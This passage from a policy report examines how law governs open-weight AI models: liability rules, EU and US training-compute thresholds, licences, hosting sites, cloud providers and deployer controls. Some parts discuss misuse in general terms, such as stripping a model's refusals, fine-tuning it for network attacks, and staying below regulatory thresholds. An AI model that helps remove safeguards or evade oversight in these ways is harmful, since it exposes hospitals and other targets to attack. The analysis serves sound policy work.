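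When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the EU directive also makes businesses inside the EU liable, such as the importer or the manufacturer's official representative. An injured person who cannot identify any responsible business in the EU can ask a distributor to name one, and a distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. These rules work for physical goods, which someone has to ship. But a person in Paris can download weights straight from a foreign site without an importer, and it is uncertain whether the site counts as a distributor. The directive is more useful against a European company that builds a foreign model into its own product, because that company is liable as the product's manufacturer.

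Legitimate businesses therefore have a reason to choose their models carefully, but criminals don't. If only American developers faced strict rules, criminals could still use the leading Chinese models.

### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody finds the person responsible. The European Union's directive lets member states use such funds, preferably financed without public money, when the liable business is insolvent or no one is liable. The United States has long compensated people for vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. When model weights are free, there is no sale to tax, so a fund would need another source of money, such as a levy on large developers or on companies that sell services built on AI.

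The fund would also have to decide which attacks to cover. In the earlier example, an open-weight model raised the expected harm from attacks on hospitals from $200 million to $288 million a year. In principle the fund should pay only for the extra $88 million, but it could rarely tell which attacks would have happened anyway. It would have to cover every attack in full or pay each hospital a share of its losses, about 31% in this example.

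A fund makes developers more careful only if the riskier ones pay more. It could make hospitals less careful, though it could pay less to those that had failed to install security updates. But it is the only one of these remedies that would pay the hospital in the example without anyone having to identify the criminal or his model. At a share of 31%, the hospital would receive about $6.1 million of its $20 million.

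## Rules triggered by training compute

A law that requires precautions before release has to specify which developers must take them. Nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is until it has been trained and tested, and it would be pointless to demand a full safety programme from every student who trains a small one. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute as the criterion, so a developer has extra duties if training its model took more than a set number of operations.

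### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate its training compute early, because it has to book chips before training and knows the planned number of parameters and tokens. A regulator can therefore learn of a large model before it exists. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, as Mertens and colleagues found. A high threshold also spares small developers. At the rental rates used earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $12 million to $56 million, and both Apertus and Marin's large model used less compute than that.

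Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, since some developers get far more out of the same compute than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, claim only that the size of a pretraining run is sometimes a proxy for risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but use it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

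Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* objects that even FLOP are hard to measure, because working chips run far below their theoretical speed. This is a problem for an outsider who can only count chips, but it matters less for the developer, which can estimate compute from its own parameter and token counts. The European Union accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

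| Rule | Training compute | Other test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ FLOP (a guide) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption) | None | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety plans, incident reports |
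| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost over $100 million | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm |

### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission uses 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a guide to which models qualify. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP, while a versatile model below the threshold can be. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that some of its examples, research models from universities and non-profits, were not typical of what the act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026)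 still gave 10²³ as the current figure in July.

A provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

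This exemption requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, but not the training code. The licence condition is harder to meet. A licence that limits the model to research, or makes companies with many users pay, does not qualify, although it may forbid especially dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate. A developer can sell optional support, but loses the exemption if the model is available only through its own website and that site charges for access or shows paid advertisements.

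The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", a category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Protecting the weights makes sense before release but achieves little once anyone can download them.

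A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute. It cannot avoid the duties by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are equivalent. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document listed the designation criteria among this year's lower-priority work.

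The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. An order to withdraw an open-weight model could not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

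Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions between its staff and developers. The office has limited staff to do more. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) notes that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Small foreign developers of open models are likely to get much less attention, and because they need no representative in the EU, the Commission may have trouble finding anyone there to deal with.

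### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any fine-tuning they do themselves. They must publish basic information about a new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

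New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now uses the same two figures. Neither law exempts open-weight models or requires a developer to control copies after release. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer under SB 53, because it has not used 10²⁶ FLOP itself.

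Meyer and Tsang's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* notes that no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2024, so the EU's threshold covered the leading models of the day, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ covered only future models. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 suggest that the largest models passed the American threshold in 2025. Most open-weight developers with modest computing power remain far below it.

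### Responsibility for modified copies

In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification took more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. The new provider has to document only its own changes and data, but if the original posed systemic risk, it also takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

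The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new text takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would have treated people who modify large models more strictly than people who make the same change to small ones. That reasoning is fair, but the amount of extra training is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a model has become. In the hospital example, the six-person company added the skill the criminal needed with about 1/2,500 of the compute that would have made it a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold.

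SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later, took nearly the opposite approach. It would have treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep its model and any derivatives from creating an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

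Suppose a laboratory had published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a stranger had then removed its refusals over a weekend. The modified copy would still have been a derivative of the laboratory's model. The laboratory would have needed to show that it had taken reasonable care to guard against such changes before publishing. Only someone who spent tens of millions of dollars on further training would have replaced the laboratory as the developer.

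Meyer and Tsang thought the bill could discourage open releases because it required protection against "unsafe post-training modifications", and it was hard to say what protection would be enough for a model that people are meant to modify. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. That duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but it was unclear what counted as control once the weights were published. Interconnects expected the rule on derivatives to make organisations more wary of publishing. It argued that developers should answer only for known harms native to the model, and that whoever deploys the model should answer for the rest.

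The bill was right to hold developers responsible for models whose refusals had been removed, since a developer can easily foresee this and test a copy without refusals. It was harsher on developers whose models became dangerous through skills that other people added, though the standard of reasonable care would have softened this. Newsom objected for a different reason, writing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

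Williams and colleagues suggest requiring original developers to reduce the risks from modification. Modifiers would get voluntary guidance, with binding duties only for those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They warn that modifiers are too numerous and varied for one set of rules to suit all. A duty on people who train models to break into networks would affect few modifiers, and would have applied to the six-person company.

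### Four models under the rules

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open model, was trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. EU law treats a model trained with this much compute as general-purpose, but the amount is only 40% of what triggers the presumption of systemic risk. If the model's licence qualifies as open-source, the developer must have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. California and New York require nothing, however rich the developer is, because the compute is only 4% of their threshold. A developer can therefore release a model only months behind the frontier, as R1 was, without having to test it for dangerous skills, unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

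Suppose someone lightly fine-tunes that model, using as much compute as the six-person company did, 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To become a provider in the EU, the modifier would have to use about 1,600 times as much, which would cost roughly $1.6 million to $7.5 million, so it has no obligations under the rules for models. SB 1047 would not have made the original developer responsible either, because the original model was too small to be covered. If the fine-tuning taught the model to attack networks, none of these laws would require anyone to check how well it had learned to do so.

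**A small model distilled from a closed one.** A company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then on 4 billion tokens of a closed model's answers. The total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.004 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.6 × 10²² FLOP,

just below the EU's guide for general-purpose models. The European Commission does not count the compute that trained the teacher. For the higher threshold, a developer must count the operations the teacher performed to write the answers, unless the answers are public, but these are few. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters wrote 100 billion tokens, it would add 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the threshold.

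The Commission could still treat this model as general-purpose if it did a wide range of tasks well. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The last step here would cost around $1,000 at most, so that version would not have covered this model either.

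Covenant-72B was trained with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold and far below all the other thresholds. It is hard to say who its provider is, because dozens of strangers supplied the chips. When many people build a model together, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though it may sometimes be the group itself. A site that only stores the weights is not the provider.

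The best candidate is therefore the team that designed the run and published the result. The participants lent computing power and did not put the model on the market. If the licence qualified, the team would need a copyright policy and a data summary. It would have no obligations if the release was not part of a commercial activity, because the act counts a model as placed on the market only when it is supplied as part of one.

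The answer would be less clear for a model like Teutonic-I, which participants took turns to improve. Suppose ten people work on a model one after another, and each adds 20% to the compute used so far. The total grows about sixfold, but no one adds as much as a third of the compute used before their turn. The one-third rule doesn't add the steps together, so the Commission would have to treat the organiser as the provider of the whole model or leave most of the training unaccounted for.

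### When less compute is enough

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and estimates of the rate range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how the compute needed for a dangerous capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today would fall if the rate holds.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
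| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

After three years at the middle rate, a developer could produce the skill for $120,000 to $560,000, and the model would barely count as general-purpose under EU rules.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this will eventually defeat any system built on compute thresholds. He has in mind an international ban on training above a fixed amount, with inspectors watching the large data centres. Such a ban works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters of chips and everything trainable below the threshold is safe. His argument then runs as follows:

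1. As methods improve, developers become able to train a dangerous model below the threshold.
2. Governments have to lower the threshold to catch it, and so restrict more harmless models as well.
3. The compute needed keeps falling until clusters too small to monitor are enough.
4. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would do, and no government could enforce the rule.

Two other developments could speed this up. Many small clusters can train a model together over the internet. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. Developers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it reason longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and restricting research that makes training more efficient. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse,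 because nobody can make people forget a published method.

The argument about the threshold itself is sound, because a fixed number of FLOP will not catch a fixed level of danger for long. But the last two steps matter less for laws that only require tests and reports before publication, since a developer that publishes weights reveals itself, while a regulator enforcing a ban has to find secret training runs. Barnett himself says that monitoring every training run may not be relevant to systems based on liability or reporting. Such laws can keep working at low thresholds for developers who give their names, but they will not stop a criminal who trains his own model and publishes nothing.

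In Europe, by contrast, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for systemic risk to relieve local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold outdated and wanted it raised, according to Euronews (2025). By April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote.

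The two sides want the threshold for different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to identify models that can do a certain amount of harm should fall as training becomes more efficient. The EU's definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. A hospital with old equipment needs a threshold based on harm, because a model that can break into its network is no less dangerous after better models appear.

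### The cliff near the frontier

AI Frontiers instead objects that thresholds create a "regulatory cliff" for open models. A developer has few duties below the threshold, but just above it must meet standards that lawmakers and courts interpret in very different ways and that come mostly from the practice of closed companies. Those companies can comply more easily because they can monitor their users and withdraw their models. A developer with a model near the threshold may decide to train a smaller one or keep the weights private.

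In the EU, a small increase in training compute can add many duties for an open developer. A developer that uses 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP must have a copyright policy and publish a data summary. If it uses 2% more, it must also provide the documentation from which it was exempt and meet all the systemic-risk duties. Based on the relationship that Mertens and colleagues found, the extra 2% would raise a model's score on their test from 50% to about 50.2%.

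It is less clear how many releases the cliff has prevented. AI Frontiers gives OpenAI and Meta as examples of companies that kept their best models closed, but both publicly cited uncertainty about the risks as their reason. The article also raises concerns about open-ended liability, but crossing the EU's threshold mainly brings duties to test, document and report. That complaint was stronger against SB 1047, which tied its threshold to responsibility for other people's modifications. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid most of this problem for small developers by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

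Lawmakers could add duties in steps as training compute rises. A developer might have to publish the results of a simple misuse test from 10²³ FLOP, arrange an outside test from 10²⁵, and run a full safety programme only if those tests found something serious. Interconnects expects companies to work around any threshold by spending more on inference, linking several specialised models or training more efficiently. Adding duties in steps would give them less reason to do this, because they would gain less by staying below each threshold.

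### Other triggers

Lawmakers could replace training compute with a trigger tied more closely to a model's danger or to its developer's ability to pay for precautions. Each alternative is harder to measure than compute or misses some of the models the rules should cover.

| Trigger | Who measures it | When | Could a small team comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Before training, with later corrections | Yes, with simple arithmetic |
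| Dangerous capability | The developer, an outside tester or a government | After training, before release | Yes for basic tests, rarely for realistic ones |
| Size of the company | Its accountants | Once a year | Yes, and it would usually be exempt |
| Number of users | Whoever runs the model | After release | Not for copies that others run |
| Intended purpose | The developer, then a regulator or court | From the design stage | Yes, unless the purpose is the banned one |

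Lawmakers care about capability, and testing a model before release is early enough to stop the weights from being published, though too late to prevent training. But Barnett points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk or a clear limit. Tests as realistic as Epoch AI's Firefox experiments are also expensive, so a small team would need a government or a charity to pay for them. The EU already defines systemic risk by capability in principle, but uses compute as a stand-in until it has better measures.

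A revenue test is simple and protects small teams from heavy paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of a model's risk. A company can pay for computing with investors' money before it earns much, and Marin used donated chips. A rule based on revenue alone would exempt a well-funded newcomer whose model is dangerous and burden a large retailer whose model is harmless, so California and New York are right to use a revenue test only in combination with another test.

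The number of users is a better measure for online services than for published weights. The AI Act lets the Commission take a model's reach into account, and presumes that reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The developer of an open model can count downloads from its own page, but one download may serve many people or none, and other sites may host copies of the weights. User numbers help show how far an accidental fault could spread, but they are nearly useless for assessing deliberate misuse, because a criminal needs only one copy.

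A rule based on purpose can ignore compute. According to Mayer Brown, amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems made to produce sexual images of children or of identifiable people without their consent, with a deadline of 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. This approach suits a harm that small image models can cause as well as large ones, and a small team can comply by not building the banned product. But the ban applies to AI systems, and it is unclear how the duty to take reasonable measures would apply to someone who publishes only weights.

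For published models, the most workable approach would use compute as an easy first filter and base a developer's further duties on test results. Modifiers would need a separate rule, because the six-person company would fall below any compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary small developers. That rule could require modifiers who train a model in a listed dangerous skill, or deliberately remove its refusals, to test the result and keep a record before publishing it, however much compute they used. The company could have done this for a few hundred dollars. The stranger who uploaded his copy under a false name would have ignored the rule, and only the site that accepted the upload could have stopped him.

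## Licences, hosting sites and deployers

The developer usually sets the first rules for how people may use a model. Its licence gives people legal permission to use the weights, and its acceptable-use policy lists forbidden purposes, such as developing weapons. The developer may also publish a model card, which describes how it made the model, what the model does well and, ideally, where it fails or becomes dangerous.

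### What developers attach to their models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It found a model card for 498 models and an explicit licence for 425, but an acceptable-use policy for only 106.

They also found safety information for 376 models, though much of it lacked detail. Many cards include a warning that the model may produce harmful content but no explanation of what the developer tested. The researchers' word search probably makes the cards look better than they are. Their search terms for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers include every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count as addressing those dangers.

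Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Documentation varied more by developer. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba, whose Qwen models made up 96 of the 500. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so many users probably don't know it exists.

The developers of 307 of the models had chosen a permissive licence, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences let people use, change and share a model for any purpose if they keep certain notices. They leave little room for limits on use. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights unconditionally, does not require the recipient to accept anything, and lists all the conditions for passing copies on. A developer that forbids surveillance in a separate policy contradicts a permission it has already given. The Open Source Initiative opposes such limits, and its definition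 of open-source software rules out licences that exclude any field of activity.

Chae and colleagues propose standard wording for acceptable-use policies and a version of Apache 2.0 for models that includes such a policy. They also propose a safety card on which the developer would name the base model and any teacher models, report how the model responded to attempted misuse, and estimate the effort needed to remove its safeguards. They acknowledge that developers may describe their own models too favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosts.

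The safety card is the most promising of these ideas because it can work without a lawsuit. The six-person company would have had to state whether it had tested a copy without refusals, and a customer could have noticed a blank answer. The new licence would face more resistance. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* makes the prohibited-use policy part of the contract. But Google released its Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, and in *Gemma 4* (2026) it promises developers that they will not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Moonshot tightened its licence for Kimi K3, but to protect its income. Willison (2026) quotes a clause in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that requires companies that sell access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in a year, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

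Restrictions also tend to disappear from licences when people build on a model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences from datasets on Hugging Face to models and then to applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When a model had an AI-specific licence, which often restricts use, applications built on it kept that type of licence only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence did not keep it. The original restriction may still apply, because an application's licence may cover only its own code, but someone who reads only that licence will not know about the restriction.

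### The military use of Llama

Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built by fine-tuning an early Llama model. Some of them worked for institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that the researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and later to help with planning and command. In another paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

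Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it could do little about it. It could terminate the researchers' licence, but they would still have the model.

The ChatBIT case is better evidence that licences are weak than that Llama helped the Chinese army much. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They used only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta research executive called "a drop in the ocean". Özcan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should worry more about who can obtain the weights than about what the licence forbids.

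### Who could sue, and what it would change

A developer that wanted to enforce its terms would first need a legal basis. Software companies usually rely on copyright, since someone who breaks the licence is copying without permission. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright probably does not cover model weights, because it protects the creative work of human authors and the weights are set by a mostly automatic process. Courts have not settled the question.

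The developer could instead sue someone for breach of contract, but only if that person accepted the terms. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept them. But other people repost models with the terms changed or missing, and people who download those copies may never have agreed to any terms.

Some American courts also reject contract claims that are effectively copyright claims. Genius, a website where fans write down song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the songs, and a federal appeals court held that copyright law ruled out the claim. Other appeals courts are more willing to enforce such contracts, so the result may depend on where the developer sues.

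| Who sues | For what | Main difficulty | What a win could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Copyright infringement | The weights may have no copyright | Damages, or an order to stop using or sharing the model |
| The developer | Breach of contract | The user must have accepted the terms | Damages or an order against that user only |
| A public authority | Breaking a law against the harmful conduct | Finding the offender | A penalty, or an order to close the service |
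| The victim | Negligence or a defective product | Proving which model caused the harm | Compensation, if the defendant can pay |

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over misuse of its model by the end of 2024. Meta had sent copyright notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Public authorities have been more active. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. It sued under California's business law, so the city did not need to rely on a licence.

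In the hospital example, if the laboratory had forbidden anyone to train its model in hacking, it could probably sue the company, which accepted the terms when it downloaded the model. But the stranger got the model from the company and the criminal got it from the stranger, so perhaps neither had a contract with the laboratory. Even if the laboratory won against all three, copies would remain in circulation and the hospital would receive nothing.

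A 2024 California law on labelling AI-generated content requires covered developers to make licensees keep the labelling function, and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. A developer that uses Apache 2.0 would have trouble complying, because the permission that licence grants is irrevocable.

Licence terms matter to companies with a reputation to protect. In March 2026, users spotted references to Kimi in Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot, Kimi's developer, said the use was authorised, but the episode suggests a well-known company would struggle to hide a breach for long. Criminals do not worry about being caught breaching a licence. Henderson and Lemley think legislators,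 rather than companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because broad private terms can discourage honest research. That is the better approach to serious misuse, since a statute applies whether or not the user agreed to it.

### What hosts can do

A host can check that an uploaded model has a complete card and a genuine licence, but it must run the model to learn whether it is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. At $200 each, simple misuse tests on all of them would cost $40 million. Partnership on AI adds that reviews before upload work poorly for developers who publish frequent revisions, and could make a neutral host look like a publisher.

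Hosts therefore act mainly on complaints. Hugging Face's content policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, allows its staff to ask for changes, lower a model's ranking, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, remove it, or suspend the account. In its guidance on reporting models, the company also mentions making a model private and gating it, which means people must request access before downloading it.

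These powers have not kept harmful models off the site. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude images, even though the testers did not try to get around safeguards. Nine tools are a small sample, but a host could easily have run the same test.

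A law could require hosts to remove a dangerous model promptly once someone reports it, but users can copy the model before it is removed. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Users organised on Discord to save the models before they were removed, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how these users moved them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short warning period, which also gave the Discord users time to copy the models.

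Hosts could make this harder by removing such models without notice and sharing fingerprints of the files so that other sites could block identical copies. But an uploader could defeat a simple fingerprint by changing a few weights, and file-sharing networks may have no operator to respond to complaints.

Even so, removal would have helped somewhat in the hospital example. The criminal downloaded the stranger's copy months after it appeared. If the host had taken it down within a week, the criminal would have had to find another copy or spend a weekend removing the refusals himself. That might stop an attacker who depended on other people's work, though it would hardly slow a skilled one.

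The law would have to define what hosts must remove, or hosts might delete whatever attracts complaints. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports an example of uneven removal. A narrow duty could cover models made for sexual abuse, and models that have had their refusals removed and been trained in a listed dangerous skill. For the second group, a host could require uploaders to prove their identity and could limit downloads to vetted users, since honest security researchers also need these models. An uploader could leave the removal of refusals out of the model's description, so the host would also need to test suspicious uploads.

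### Cloud companies

Some cloud companies rent out machines on which the customer installs and runs the model. These companies know who pays and can see unusual network traffic, but normally do not read the prompts. Others run the model themselves and sell its answers, so they have much the same control over its use as the developer of a closed model.

Companies don't always use this control. OctoML ran open image models for Civitai's users on rented Amazon servers and could see what the models produced. Its executives said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML and Civitai announced new measures after 404 Media's investigation. None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI's Firefox experiments intervened.

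A company that runs models has a direct contract with its customers, which the original developer often lacks. Databricks, for example, forbids customers to use the Kimi models it runs to build competing products. It could also forbid customers to attack other people's networks with them, and cut off those who did.

Checking the identities of customers who rent chips is useful, but it is hard to decide whom to check. A dozen rented chips can run even the largest open models, so a rule that covered only very large rentals would miss a criminal running one model. Checking every customer would catch more criminals, but they can use stolen identities or buy through a reseller.

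Monitoring prompts also intrudes on the many honest customers who choose open models to keep their data private. Partnership on AI points to encrypted messaging, where services can reduce some abuse without reading messages. A cloud company could likewise look for a machine that suddenly probes hundreds of outside networks, then ask the customer to explain.

Monitoring duties matter most for large models, which few people can run at home. When Kimi K3's weights came out, seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. A criminal turned away by one company could try the other six, so the duties would have to cover all seven, including those abroad.

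Running a large model does not always require a cloud company. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters, Willison expected that two $10,000 Apple computers could run it. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but a gang that extorts millions from hospitals can. Small models don't need such expensive hardware. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, fits on a gaming graphics card.

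### Deployers: tools, permissions and logs

A language model by itself only produces text. To break into a network, it needs other software that carries out its commands and returns the results. The deployer chooses that software and decides what the model can access.

A security firm using the six-person company's model to test a client's network can limit the model to the client's own addresses, give it a temporary password with few privileges, and require a person to approve any step that could interrupt a service. It can also log each instruction, command and approval somewhere the model cannot alter. If the model sends commands towards a neighbouring hospital's network, the address limit should block them, and the logs will show who set the model up badly.

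Such controls can prevent much accidental harm and some deliberate misuse by employees or customers. Victims could also use the logs as evidence in court. Legislators could scale the controls to the task, so that a firm using a model to summarise meetings would need far fewer than one that lets it change hospital records.

Safeguards such as limiting a model's tools and keeping logs depend on a deployer who wants to prevent harm. Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse, and suggests that product-safety rules are better suited to recklessness. The criminal in the hospital example deployed the model himself, gave it every tool it needed, and had no reason to keep logs for the police.

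### Rules that match each role

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on ordinary software, shows how legislators can match duties to what each party controls. It sets security requirements for digital products. Slater notes that it largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software that businesses use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but does not take on all the duties of a manufacturer.

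A similar arrangement would suit a non-profit group that publishes a model. The group could keep an address for reports of dangerous behaviour, publish known faults and warn the main hosts, without having to monitor copies. It should still have to test any model near the frontier before releasing it.

California's age-attestation law made operating systems ask for users' ages and pass an age range to applications. The original version burdened the volunteers behind Linux and also seemed to make people who contributed pieces of code responsible. The 2026 revision exempts distributors of openly licensed software and limits the law to complete consumer applications and operating systems. Colorado has taken a similar approach.

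But a licence is an imperfect sign of who has control, because a rich company could use an open licence and still run the account system. The same exemption would work badly for AI. It would cover a large laboratory that published a dangerous model under Apache 2.0, and it would give developers another reason to drop their use restrictions. A better rule would depend on what each party can actually do.

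### When the model runs on one home computer

Once someone has a small model on a home computer, cloud companies have no customer to check, and a deployer's duties fall on the user. The licence may still bind him, but the developer will probably never learn if he breaks it. A hosting site can remove its own copy of the model but not his.

Once someone has downloaded a model to misuse it, the only duties that still work are those others carried out beforehand. If the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, he has to supply it himself. If the host refused to carry a version made for abuse, he has to find or make one. Neither precaution is certain to stop him, but both work without anyone watching his computer.

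Criminal law also applies to him, though the police usually need evidence from outside the computer, such as a ransom payment or an image he has posted. Whichever model produced the image, social media companies can remove it and keep records of who uploaded it.

Duties on cloud companies can therefore only delay misuse. If open models keep trailing the frontier by about as much as they do now, a new skill will appear in large open models roughly four to six months before someone can run a model with that skill on a single graphics card at home. A gang with $20,000 for hardware may be able to do so sooner.

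## Government review, limits on publication and safe harbours

Hosts, cloud companies and deployers can act only after somebody has published the weights. A government's main options for acting sooner are to make developers test a model before they publish it, make developers apply for a licence, control exports of weights and of the chips used for training, and ban some models.

### What a government has to be able to do

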